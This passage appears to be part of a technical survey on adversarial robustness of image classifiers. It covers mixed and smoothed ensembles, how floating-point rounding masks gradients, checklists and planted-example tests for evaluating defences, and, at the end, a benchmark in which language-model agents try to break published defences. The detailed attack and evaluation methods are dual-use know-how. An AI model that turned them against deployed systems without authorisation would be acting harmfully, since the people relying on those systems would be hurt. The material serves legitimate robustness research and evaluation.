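When the robust network misclassified an unaltered image, its margin averaged only 0.434, with a median of 0.378. The mixture becomes more accurate because the accurate network can override some of these low-margin mistakes. At α = 0.8 it can override only those with margins below 0.25, which leaves most of them uncorrected. At α = 0.7 the threshold rises to 0.43 and more than half can be corrected, but the accurate network can also override more of the robust network's correct answers under attack.

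These are margins at the worst points PGD found, and a better attack might find worse ones. The condition is therefore plausible but unproven for adversarially trained networks like this one.

The mixture's behaviour under attack fits the guarantee. As α passed one half, accuracy under PGD on the whole mixture rose quickly from near zero to more than 30%, and there is no obvious reason for gradient masking to start at that value. For α above 0.55, adversarial examples computed on either network alone never did more damage than the direct attack, so one of the usual signs of masking was absent.

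The two networks' margins also suggest that the gradients are useful here. Averaging probabilities hides the gradient when the members that are still right are more certain than the fooled ones. In this pair, the fooled network was usually more certain, with an average margin of 0.998 in its wrong answers under PGD. In a two-class approximation, margins of 0.998 for the fooled network and 0.933 for the robust one give the robust network about 30 times as much influence on the gradient, even before counting its larger weight, so the attack concentrates on the network it still has to fool.

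### Letting a third network choose the weight

A fixed α is a compromise, since the accurate network is better on unaltered images and the robust one is better on most attacked images. Bai and colleagues added a small mixing network that uses the internal features of both classifiers to set α for each image, a method they call adaptive smoothing.

The mixing network gives an attacker a new target, because the fragile network dominates the prediction if an altered image makes the mixing network output a low α. Bai and colleagues tested four attacks: PGD without the mixing network's gradient, PGD with it, AutoAttack, and a version of AutoAttack with an added component designed to lower α. The table shows the results on CIFAR-100, where the robust network alone had 69.17% accuracy on unaltered images, 40.86% under PGD and 36.98% under AutoAttack.

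| Attack used to train the mixing network | Unaltered | PGD, partial gradient | PGD, full gradient | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, also lowering α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, partial gradient | 83.99% | 40.04% | 30.59% | 23.54% | 23.78% |
| PGD, full gradient | 83.96% | 39.80% | 34.48% | 26.37% | 26.17% |
| AutoAttack | 80.90% | 39.26% | 38.92% | 32.94% | 32.80% |

The first mixture gained almost 15 points of accuracy. Its robustness fell by less than one point under the partial-gradient attack but by more than 13 points under AutoAttack. The mixing network had learned to recognise the attack in its training data and was much worse at recognising stronger ones. Training on AutoAttack's gradient attacks reduced the drop in robustness to four points.

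For their strongest models, Bai and colleagues also restricted α to between 0.96 and 1 on CIFAR-10 and to at least 0.815 on CIFAR-100. Even an attacker who fully controls the mixing network can't push α below these limits. The robust network's output, as it enters the mixture, then needs a margin of only 0.04 on CIFAR-10 and at most 0.23 on CIFAR-100. The guarantee therefore limits the damage even if the mixing network fails.

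AutoAttack warns of possible gradient masking when Square, its black-box attack, lowers accuracy by at least 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. It gave no warning for these models, but it did for another CIFAR-10 defence, whose measured accuracy of 71.28% later fell to 64.20% under an adaptive attack.

### MixedNUTS

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) drops the mixing network and instead changes how confident the two classifiers are. The method needs no training.

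1. Replace the accurate network's probabilities with a 1 for its chosen class and a 0 for every other class.
2. Standardise the robust network's logits, so that they have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for each image.
3. Shift them down by a constant and squash the ones that end up negative towards zero.
4. Raise the results to a power, between 2.7 and 4 in the main experiments, and multiply them by a scale factor.
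5. Apply softmax and mix the two sets of probabilities with a fixed α.

Steps 3 and 4 widen large margins and shrink small ones. With the constants for CIFAR-100, standardised logits of 6 and 3 for the top two classes give a margin of almost 1. Logits of 3.2 and 3.0 give a margin of about 0.004 if the other 98 logits are well below them. The weight α is 0.986, so the threshold is 0.014. The robust network therefore determines the prediction in the first case, but the accurate network can determine it in the second, despite having only 1.4% of the weight.

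A search over 512 combinations chooses the constants. They must leave a large enough margin on 98.5% (99% for ImageNet) of the images that the robust network classifies correctly under attack. The table compares both kinds of mixture with the robust networks they contain.

| Dataset and mixture | Robust network, unaltered | Robust network, AutoAttack | Mixture, unaltered | Mixture, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
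| CIFAR-10, adaptive smoothing | 93.25% | 70.69% | 95.23% | 68.06% |
| CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS | 93.27% | 71.07% | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100, adaptive smoothing | 75.22% | 42.67% | 85.21% | 38.72% |
| CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS | 75.22% | 42.67% | 83.08% | 41.80% |
| ImageNet, MixedNUTS | 78.92% | 59.56% | 81.48% | 58.50% |

On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS gains 7.9 points of accuracy on unaltered images and loses 0.9 points under attack. Adaptive smoothing gains 10 points and loses 4.

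Step 1 masks gradients by design, because a vector of ones and zeros has no useful gradient. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this, and the MixedNUTS figures in the table come from an adapted version of AutoAttack. The attack computes gradients on a substitute mixture, in which the accurate network uses its ordinary softmax and 90% of the robust network's share skips the transformation in steps 2 to 4. It then tests each altered image on the real classifier.

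The second of these changes mattered on CIFAR-100. Without it, measured accuracy was 42.97%, which was suspicious because it was slightly higher than the robust network's own accuracy. Square found only 12 vulnerable images that the gradient attacks had missed, or 0.12 points on a test set of 10,000, which was too few to trigger AutoAttack's warning. With the better gradients from this change, accuracy fell by 1.17 points, and Square found no vulnerable images that the gradient attacks had missed. So the absence of a warning doesn't rule out a small amount of masking.

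The guarantee offers another check. If the estimated margins were exact, MixedNUTS would keep at least 98.5% of the robust network's accuracy under attack, or 99% on ImageNet. That would be at least 70.0% on CIFAR-10, 42.0% on CIFAR-100 and 59.0% on ImageNet. The measured figures are slightly lower, at 69.7%, 41.8% and 58.5%, probably because the margins came from an imperfect attack on a sample of images. The estimate based on the robust network alone is within half a percentage point of the result from attacking the whole mixture, which is good evidence that mixing causes little gradient masking. Most of the remaining doubt is therefore about the robust network, and researchers have far more experience attacking single networks of that kind.

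When Bai and colleagues submitted the paper, MixedNUTS ranked second for robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and third on CIFAR-10, compared with models on the RobustBench leaderboard. Newer models have overtaken it on CIFAR-10. The most robust one in Bunzel's 2026 review is 5.6 points more accurate than MixedNUTS under AutoAttack but 1.6 points less accurate on unaltered images. A mixture can use a newer network as its robust half, so its rank depends more on the networks it combines than on the mixing rule.

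### Why similar members can favour logits

Using MORA, Yu and colleagues found that averaging logits was usually the more robust rule, but all the members of their ensembles were meant to resist attack. Bai and colleagues combined one network that resists attack with one that almost never does.

Whether averaging logits or probabilities works better depends on which members are more confident under attack. Averaging logits helps when the members that are still correct have the larger margins, as may often happen in DVERGE ensembles. In Bai and colleagues' mixture, the fooled member is extremely confident, so averaging probabilities helps by limiting its influence.

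The weights matter too, because Bai and colleagues know in advance which network is robust and give it at least half the total weight. In an equally weighted ensemble, the attacker chooses which members to fool, and no single member has enough weight to keep the predicted label unchanged by itself. The mixture results therefore don't show that averaging probabilities would make a DVERGE ensemble more robust, and the DVERGE results don't suggest that a mixture should use a fragile network's logits.

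### Averaging over noise

For most robust networks, nobody can prove how large the margin is throughout the allowed region. Randomised smoothing is an exception. It averages the outputs of one network $f$ over many noisy copies of the image:

$$h(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\left[f(x+\xi)\right]$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value. This is probability averaging in which every member is the same network looking at a different copy.

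If an attacker shifts the image slightly, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, but the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one. The network has to treat the shared copies the same way, so the average can't change much. To be exact, let $\Phi^{-1}$ be the function that converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28. A shift of L2 length $d$ changes $\Phi^{-1}(h_i)$ by at most $d/\sigma$ for any class. The top class can fall by that much while the runner-up rises by the same amount, so the label is safe up to a distance of

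$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(h_{\text{top}}) - \Phi^{-1}(h_{\text{second}})\right)$$

With σ = 0.5 and averaged probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.64.

This calculation doesn't use gradients. The network $f$ can have a saturated softmax or return only labels, in which case $h$ counts votes and PGD has no gradient to follow. The guarantee still holds because it covers every perturbation of that length, including ones that no known attack would find. A model can therefore have real robustness even when its gradients are completely masked, but the evidence for that robustness can't come from a gradient attack.

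The guarantee requires a lot of computation. The average is over infinitely many copies, which Bai and colleagues approximated with 10,000 per image, so one label took 10,000 runs of the network. A strict guarantee must also account for the error from using a finite sample. More noise gives larger radii but makes the images harder to classify, which lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

The radius is also an L2 distance, so it is a poor match for the usual bound on each pixel. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and changing all of them by 8/255 moves the image an L2 distance of 1.74, almost three times the radius in the example. With σ = 0.5, the top class would need an averaged probability of about 0.9998 for the radius to cover that change.

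A smoothed network can serve as the robust half of a mixture, but the certified radius shrinks because the smoothed network must also outweigh the accurate one. With α = 0.8, the radius in the example falls from 0.64 to 0.29. Bai and colleagues compared such mixtures with plain smoothed networks that used less noise and had the same accuracy on unaltered images. Using the formula above and its counterpart for mixtures, they could certify more images with the plain networks. Bai and colleagues suggest that smoothed networks are often right by only a small margin under large perturbations, which makes them less suitable for mixing than adversarially trained ones.

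### When the attacker cannot see the model

Some defenders make the weaker claim that their ensemble resists attackers who don't have its weights. Koziak and Guo (2026) make this claim for SAFER, the defence they propose in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*. SAFER protects classifiers that keep adapting to the unlabelled images they receive after deployment. Adversarial examples are especially harmful to these classifiers because they can corrupt the adaptation, which can cause later images to be misclassified.

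SAFER makes four randomly altered copies of each image. Each copy is blurred or otherwise filtered to remove fine detail, and may also have noise, colour changes or a rotation. SAFER then compares the network's internal features for the original and the copies, discards the version whose features are least similar to the rest, and takes a weighted average of the class probabilities for the others.

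SAFER was tested against an attacker who trains a separate network on similar data, uses PGD to compute adversarial examples on it at 8/255, and feeds them to the deployed classifier. On a set of art paintings, this attack reduced the accuracy of Tent, a common self-adjusting method, to 4.98%, while SAFER's accuracy was 73.10%. When the attacker used AutoAttack instead of PGD, SAFER's accuracy was 73.31%. The filtering probably accounts for much of this protection, because compressing each image as a JPEG raised Tent's accuracy from 27.83% to 75.82%, averaged over paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches. SAFER's average was 79.83%.

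Koziak and Guo also tested an attacker who knows the defence and can compute gradients through it. With one random draw of the altered copies per step, accuracy on the paintings fell to 13–18%, depending on the version of SAFER. With eight draws, the expectation over transformation attack reduced it to 6–7%. Plain averaging did about as badly as weighted averaging. Koziak and Guo call this a "genuine negative result" and claim robustness only to transferred attacks.

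That claim is fair but narrow. The AutoAttack test adds little support, because PGD had already brought the attacker's own network close to 0% accuracy, and AutoAttack was never run directly on the deployed classifier. Even its black-box component queried only the attacker's network. The results therefore don't cover an attacker who can send images to the deployed classifier and learn from its answers. A better transfer attack might also succeed more often, as attacks with momentum did in Dong and colleagues' experiments.

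## How to tell masked gradients from robustness (2021–2026)

Koziak and Guo attacked SAFER through its own gradients and succeeded, so they knew the defence was weak. When such an attack fails, the evaluator has to find out whether the gradients were reliable. Rounding is the easiest fault to check for, because it can erase part or all of a gradient before the attack takes its first step.

### What rounding removes

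Most networks run in 32-bit arithmetic, where the next number after 1 is $1 + 2^{-23}$, or about 1.00000012. With two classes, if the true class's logit leads by $d$, the softmax divides by $1 + e^{-d}$. Once $e^{-d}$ drops below $2^{-24}$, this sum rounds to 1, and so does the true class's probability. The other class's probability can still be represented, because 32-bit numbers are spaced much more closely near 0 than near 1.

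| Arithmetic | True class's probability rounds to 1 above a lead of | Other class's probability rounds to 0 above a lead of |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 7.6 | 17.3 |
| 32-bit | 16.6 | 104 |
| 64-bit | 36.7 | 745 |

Some hardware treats the very smallest numbers as 0, which lowers the 32-bit limit in the last column to about 87.

The gradient therefore disappears in two stages. For a single network with true class $y$ and other class $o$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

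$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\nabla z_y + p_o \nabla z_o$$

In exact arithmetic, $1 - p_y$ equals $p_o$, so the gradient follows the difference between the two logits. Above a lead of 16.6, the computed value of $1 - p_y$ is exactly zero, and only $p_o \nabla z_o$ remains. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the cat logit by 1 and the dog logit by 0.1. To turn a cat into a dog, the attacker should darken the pixel, but without the cat term, PGD brightens it. Taking the sign of the gradient doesn't fix this, because the sign is wrong. The computed value of $1 - p_y$ is also inaccurate before it reaches zero, and at a lead of 15 it is about 17% too large.

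In a probability-output ensemble, this rounding happens inside each member separately. With leads of 20, 20 and −10, the two members that are still right lose the term for the true class, but the fooled member keeps it because its probability for that class is close to 0, where the arithmetic is precise. Rounding therefore adds to the imbalance that already lets a fooled member dominate the attack.

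### Ballot classifiers with no gradient

Rounding can hide gradients even in an undefended network. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained single classifiers to tell filled-in ballot bubbles from empty ones, an easy task on which the networks become extremely certain. They then ran PGD on 500 marks and 500 blanks. At the first step, the whole gradient of a ResNet-20 trained only on clear examples was exactly zero for all 1,000 images. For a small convolutional network, it was zero for all the marks and none of the blanks.

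The table shows the ResNet-20's accuracy under APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The loss was either cross-entropy or a plain difference of logits. At a perturbation limit of 255/255, the attacker can turn any image into any other.

| Training images and attack loss | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear examples, cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
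| Clear examples, logits | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Borderline marks added, cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| Borderline marks added, logits | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Attacks using cross-entropy loss left both networks with much of their accuracy, even when the perturbation was unlimited. Changing the loss fixed this. Ordinary PGD and a momentum attack had the same problem, leaving the first network at 100% accuracy and the second at about 17%. A one-step attack, however, reduced the first network's accuracy to 0% at the largest bound. This is hard to reconcile with a gradient that was exactly zero at the start, and Mahmood and colleagues don't explain it.

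The first network resists small perturbations, since the repaired attack lowered its accuracy by only half a point at 16/255, but the second has no robustness. When the gradient is exactly zero, a failed attack therefore doesn't show whether the network is robust.

Mahmood and colleagues also worked through two borderline marks by hand. One had logits of 49.2 and −48.6, a lead of 97.8, and they report its second probability as 0. It is actually about $3 \times 10^{-43}$, which 32-bit arithmetic can just represent, so it becomes exactly 0 only on hardware that discards such small numbers. The other mark had a lead of 36.6, well above 16.6, so in 32-bit arithmetic it has also lost the term for its true class. A count of all-zero gradients would miss this mark because its gradient is not zero.

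### Rescaling the logits

Two of the researchers behind MORA returned to this problem with a more general analysis. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, compare the useful part of the cross-entropy gradient with the largest error that rounding could introduce. The size of the useful part depends on whether the attack is targeted and whether it has succeeded yet:

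| Attack | Before success | After success |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | $1 - p_{\text{top}}$ | $p_{\text{top}}$ |
| Targeted | $p_{\text{top}} - p_{\text{target}}$ | $1 - p_{\text{top}}$ |

Here $p_{\text{top}}$ is the probability the network assigns to its current top class. When a single network is very certain, only the targeted attack starts with a usable gradient, so switching to targeted attacks is a quick check for gradient masking. The check is less reliable for averaged probabilities, because a member that already predicts the target class can dominate the targeted loss too.

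Their remedy multiplies all the logits by $t/\Delta$ before the softmax. Here $\Delta$ is the gap between the two largest logits, and the program treats it as a constant. The largest logit then exceeds the second largest by exactly $t$, however large the original logits were. An earlier version of the loss fixed $t$ at 1, while the new one chooses $t$ at every step to make the useful part as large as possible. With two classes, their formula gives $t \approx 1.28$, so the old choice was nearly right.

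This fits their results. On 15 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, the new loss improved on the old one by at most 0.19 points. Compared with plain cross-entropy, it lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 3.2 points on 14 of the networks. On the other, a defence called neural level sets, it lowered accuracy by 39 points, from 79.12% to 40.12%, but an ordinary Carlini-Wagner loss lowered it about as far, to 40.07%.

Rounding may not explain all of this. With more than two classes, rescaling also changes how much each wrong class counts, even in exact arithmetic. On one adversarially trained network, PGD with the new loss left 47.05% accuracy while AutoAttack lowered it to 39.76%, so something other than rounding was limiting PGD.

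### A procedure for an averaged ensemble

An evaluator can check a probability-output ensemble with the eight steps below. Throughout, only the deployed ensemble decides whether an image counts as adversarial.

1. Count exact-zero gradients, both at the pixels and at each member's logits. Zeros mean that the attack had nothing to follow for those images or members. They don't mean that the images are vulnerable.
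2. Remove any repeated softmax or logarithm, including one that the attack software adds by itself. If accuracy falls, the difference was masking. If accuracy rises, try the margin loss before restoring the layer, because cross-entropy can saturate on summed logits.
3. Double the number of steps and restarts until accuracy settles. While it is still falling, the figure is unfinished. Once it settles, the search has converged, though possibly on the wrong objective.
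4. Raise the bound until accuracy reaches zero, and plot the values in between. Any accuracy that survives an unlimited perturbation is masking. A curve that barely falls between 8/255 and 16/255 is also suspicious.
5. Attack the members' logits and run the resulting images through the deployed ensemble. Use separate margins, with and without dropping fooled members, and one target class at a time. If accuracy drops, the original attack overstated robustness by at least that much.
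6. Try attacks that don't use the ensemble's gradients, such as the Square attack, the boundary attack and transfer from a separately trained model. If any of them finds adversarial examples that the white-box attack missed, the white-box attack is too weak. Include at least one that needs only labels, since saturation also hinders attacks that read probabilities.
7. Plant an adversarial example in a modified copy of the ensemble and see whether the attack finds it. This is the binarisation test, described below.
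8. Save the adversarial images and check them with a separate script. It should measure each image's distance from the original, confirm that the pixels are in range, and ask the deployed ensemble for a label.

The last step guards against underestimating the defence's robustness, while the others mostly guard against weak attacks. It would have caught the error in the first re-evaluation of CrossMax.

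### Tests that a masked defence can pass

None of these tests is enough alone. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, ran several of them on CIFAR-10 networks. The table shows accuracy for an ordinary adversarially trained network, one trained on one-step attacks at 16/255, and one trained with feature scattering, a 2019 variant of adversarial training. SPSA is a black-box attack that estimates gradients from queries.

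| Attack | Ordinary adversarial training | One-step training | Feature scattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 71.0% | 87.0% |
| One step, 8/255 | 35.0% | 77.0% | 71.5% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 29.5% | 0% | 67.5% |
| PGD, 16/255 | 8.0% | 0% | 61.5% |
| PGD, no bound | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SPSA, 8/255 | 39.0% | 1.0% | 67.0% |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 27.5% | 0% | 39.0% |

One-step training produced a network that classifies images more accurately after a one-step attack than before it, but running PGD makes the masking obvious. Masking is harder to detect in a network trained with feature scattering. PGD overstates that network's accuracy under attack by at least 28 points, yet the network passes two checks for masking. Unbounded PGD reduces its accuracy to zero, as it should, and the black-box attack beats PGD by no more than half a point.

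Masked gradients can be detected from how accuracy falls as the perturbation bound grows. Doubling the bound lowered the accuracy of feature scattering by only 6 points, compared with 21.5 for ordinary adversarial training. Gomes also suggests comparing accuracy under a one-step attack with accuracy under the strongest attack available. The gap was 32.5 points for feature scattering and 7.5 for ordinary adversarial training. The accuracy that feature scattering retains under AutoAttack may well reflect real robustness, because the automated search by Yao and colleagues did not reduce it further (37.11%, against 36.74% for AutoAttack).

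Other masked defences from earlier sections passed other tests:

| Test | Warning sign | Defence that passed despite masking or a weak attack |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-zero gradients | Zeros at the pixels | Networks behind a small denoiser |
| More steps | Accuracy keeps falling | Three-member DVERGE, nearly stable from 50 to 1,000 steps |
| Larger bound | Accuracy stays above zero | ADP and feature scattering |
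| Averaged member logits | Accuracy drops sharply | Ensembles that pick a member at random |
| Black-box attack | It beats PGD | Feature scattering, and a random choice of denoised networks |
| Binarisation test | The attack misses planted examples | EMPIR and feature scattering |

### Planting an adversarial example

The binarisation test in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) builds a network that certainly has an adversarial example near a given image, because nobody knows whether the defended network has one. For each test image, the procedure is as follows.

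1. Draw 999 random points well inside the perturbation bound, and one at a corner of the allowed region, where every pixel has changed by the full ε.
2. Run all of them through the defended network, stopping before its last layer.
3. Train a new two-class last layer that separates the corner point from the original image and the other 999. If it can't do so perfectly, skip the image.
4. Scale the new layer's weights so that its logits cover the same range as the original ones, and move its boundary almost all the way to the corner point.
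5. Run the original attack, with its original settings, and record whether it finds an adversarial example.

The corner point is adversarial by construction, so a good attack should nearly always succeed. Zimmermann and colleagues required a success rate of 95%. They also tried random guessing with a similar number of queries, because a planted example that random search can find is too easy to be a useful test.

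Zimmermann and colleagues applied this test to 13 published defences. They broke two of these themselves, and stronger attacks had already broken the rest. The original attacks failed the test for 11 of the 13 defences. One attack found only 4% of the planted examples. Its code had let the network's normalisation statistics change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues froze the statistics and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found all the planted examples, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

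The two attacks that passed show the test's limits. EMPIR's attack moved images away from the label that the ensemble predicted, instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected a mistake and made the ensemble look better. This bug has no effect in the test because the planted network classifies every unaltered image correctly, so the two labels always match. For feature scattering, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues couldn't make the test harder.

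An attack can fail the test and still be useful. Four of the improved attacks greatly reduced the defences' accuracy but scored below 95%. Even stronger attacks may therefore exist for those defences.

Each ensemble member needs its own new last layer. Zimmermann and colleagues did something similar for Verma and Swami's output codes, training an ensemble of two-class readouts. When the ensemble averages probabilities, the evaluator should keep the softmax inside each member and match each member's logit range, since the test would otherwise remove the saturation it is meant to detect. Because all the members share the same planted example, the test rarely produces inputs that one member already misclassifies while others still give the correct class a probability near one, so an attack that fails on such inputs could still pass.

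### What AutoAttack checks

AutoAttack, by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, runs four attacks without user tuning. Two are versions of APGD, one with cross-entropy and one with the difference of logits ratio (DLR). The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses a class boundary, and the fourth is Square. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that Croce and Hein tested more than 50 defended models and found accuracy lower than reported in all but one case, often by over 10 points.

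The DLR loss is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged, so the large logits of a distilled network cause no trouble. It needs at least three classes, which is why Mahmood and colleagues kept only the numerator for their ballots.

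Both APGD attacks are designed for models that return logits. If a model returns probabilities, the cross-entropy version applies a second softmax, and the DLR loss no longer cancels the scale of the logits. The documentation in Croce and Hein's AutoAttack repository therefore says to use logits, and the code warns that the outputs look like probabilities if they all lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 for each image. The code also warns about images whose gradient is exactly zero.

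An evaluator can stop the first warning by returning the logarithm of the averaged probabilities. This fixes the problem for a single network, apart from rounding, but in an ensemble it removes only the second softmax. Each member still applies its own softmax, so much of the masking may remain after the warning disappears. This would fit the MORA results, where AutoAttack did much worse against averaged probabilities than against averaged logits.

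### Searching for attacks automatically

The search program by Yao and colleagues can bypass a layer or change the loss to suit a defence, which fixed attacks can't do. To save time, it first tries its candidate attacks on a small sample of images, then repeatedly keeps the best quarter and tests them on twice as many images. It adds the best attack to a sequence, then searches again using the images on which that attack failed. Each loss can use either logits or probabilities.

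Like PGD, the search can stop too early. On one adversarially trained defence, with its usual limit of a few seconds per image, it reduced accuracy to 63.56%, hardly better than AutoAttack's 64.91%. With 30 seconds per image and attack, it reduced accuracy to 17.70%, but the search took about 26 hours. The result also depends on which components the search can combine. On another defence, the query-based attack NES reduces accuracy to 0.16%. When Yao and colleagues removed NES from the search, the best combination of the remaining components reduced accuracy to 2.31%.

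Talluri's Auto-ART is meant to detect masking before any compute-heavy attack runs. It flags a model when at least two of three signals exceed a threshold: the average size of the loss gradient, the difference between white-box and black-box success rates, and the gradient's sensitivity to noise. It flagged 92% of 12 configurations with known masking, and 67% without the first signal. But Talluri chose the gradient-size threshold to reach 92% on the same 12 configurations, so the figure is not an independent test.

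The first signal would also miss masking caused by saturation. Talluri counts a large gradient as a sign of masking, which suits networks like the one Gomes trained on one-step attacks, where the loss rises steeply close to the image and then falls again. But a saturated softmax gives a tiny gradient, so a badly masked ensemble would score close to zero and appear unmasked. The signal may also flag models that aren't masked. One of the two leaderboard models it flagged was a fast adversarially trained network in which Gomes found no masking. In Yu and colleagues' tests, that network's accuracy was 45.75% under cross-entropy and 43.21% under AutoAttack. Its gradients may be larger simply because it is less robust than the other models.

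### AI agents as attackers

Language models that write and run code could in principle carry out the whole evaluation of a defence, from reading the paper to inventing the attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how well they do this. An agent receives the paper and code for a defence and has to produce images that fool the defended model. A program can score the images directly, so nobody has to judge the agent's reasoning.

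The benchmark has 51 implementations from real research code and 24 from a self-study course that rewrote published defences to make them as easy to analyse as possible. Much of the effort went into finding real code that still worked. Carlini and colleagues started with over 600,000 papers, narrowed them to 211 suitable defences with public code, and could run only 46.

In March 2025, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course defences but only 13% of the real ones. The agent that did best on the real defences broke 21% of them and 54% of the course versions. Some of the defences had published attacks that the models might have seen in training, but even giving the agent the attack paper didn't significantly improve its success rate. The main difficulty seems to have been working with messy research code.

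Carlini and colleagues warn that breaking one of their implementations is not conclusive evidence against the defence itself, since they may have simplified it or chosen poor settings. An agent's failure to break a defence is weak evidence of robustness, for the same reason that a failed run of PGD is. The success rates come from early 2025 models, and agents have become far more capable since then, so 21% is a poor guide to how many published defences they could break at the end of 2026.
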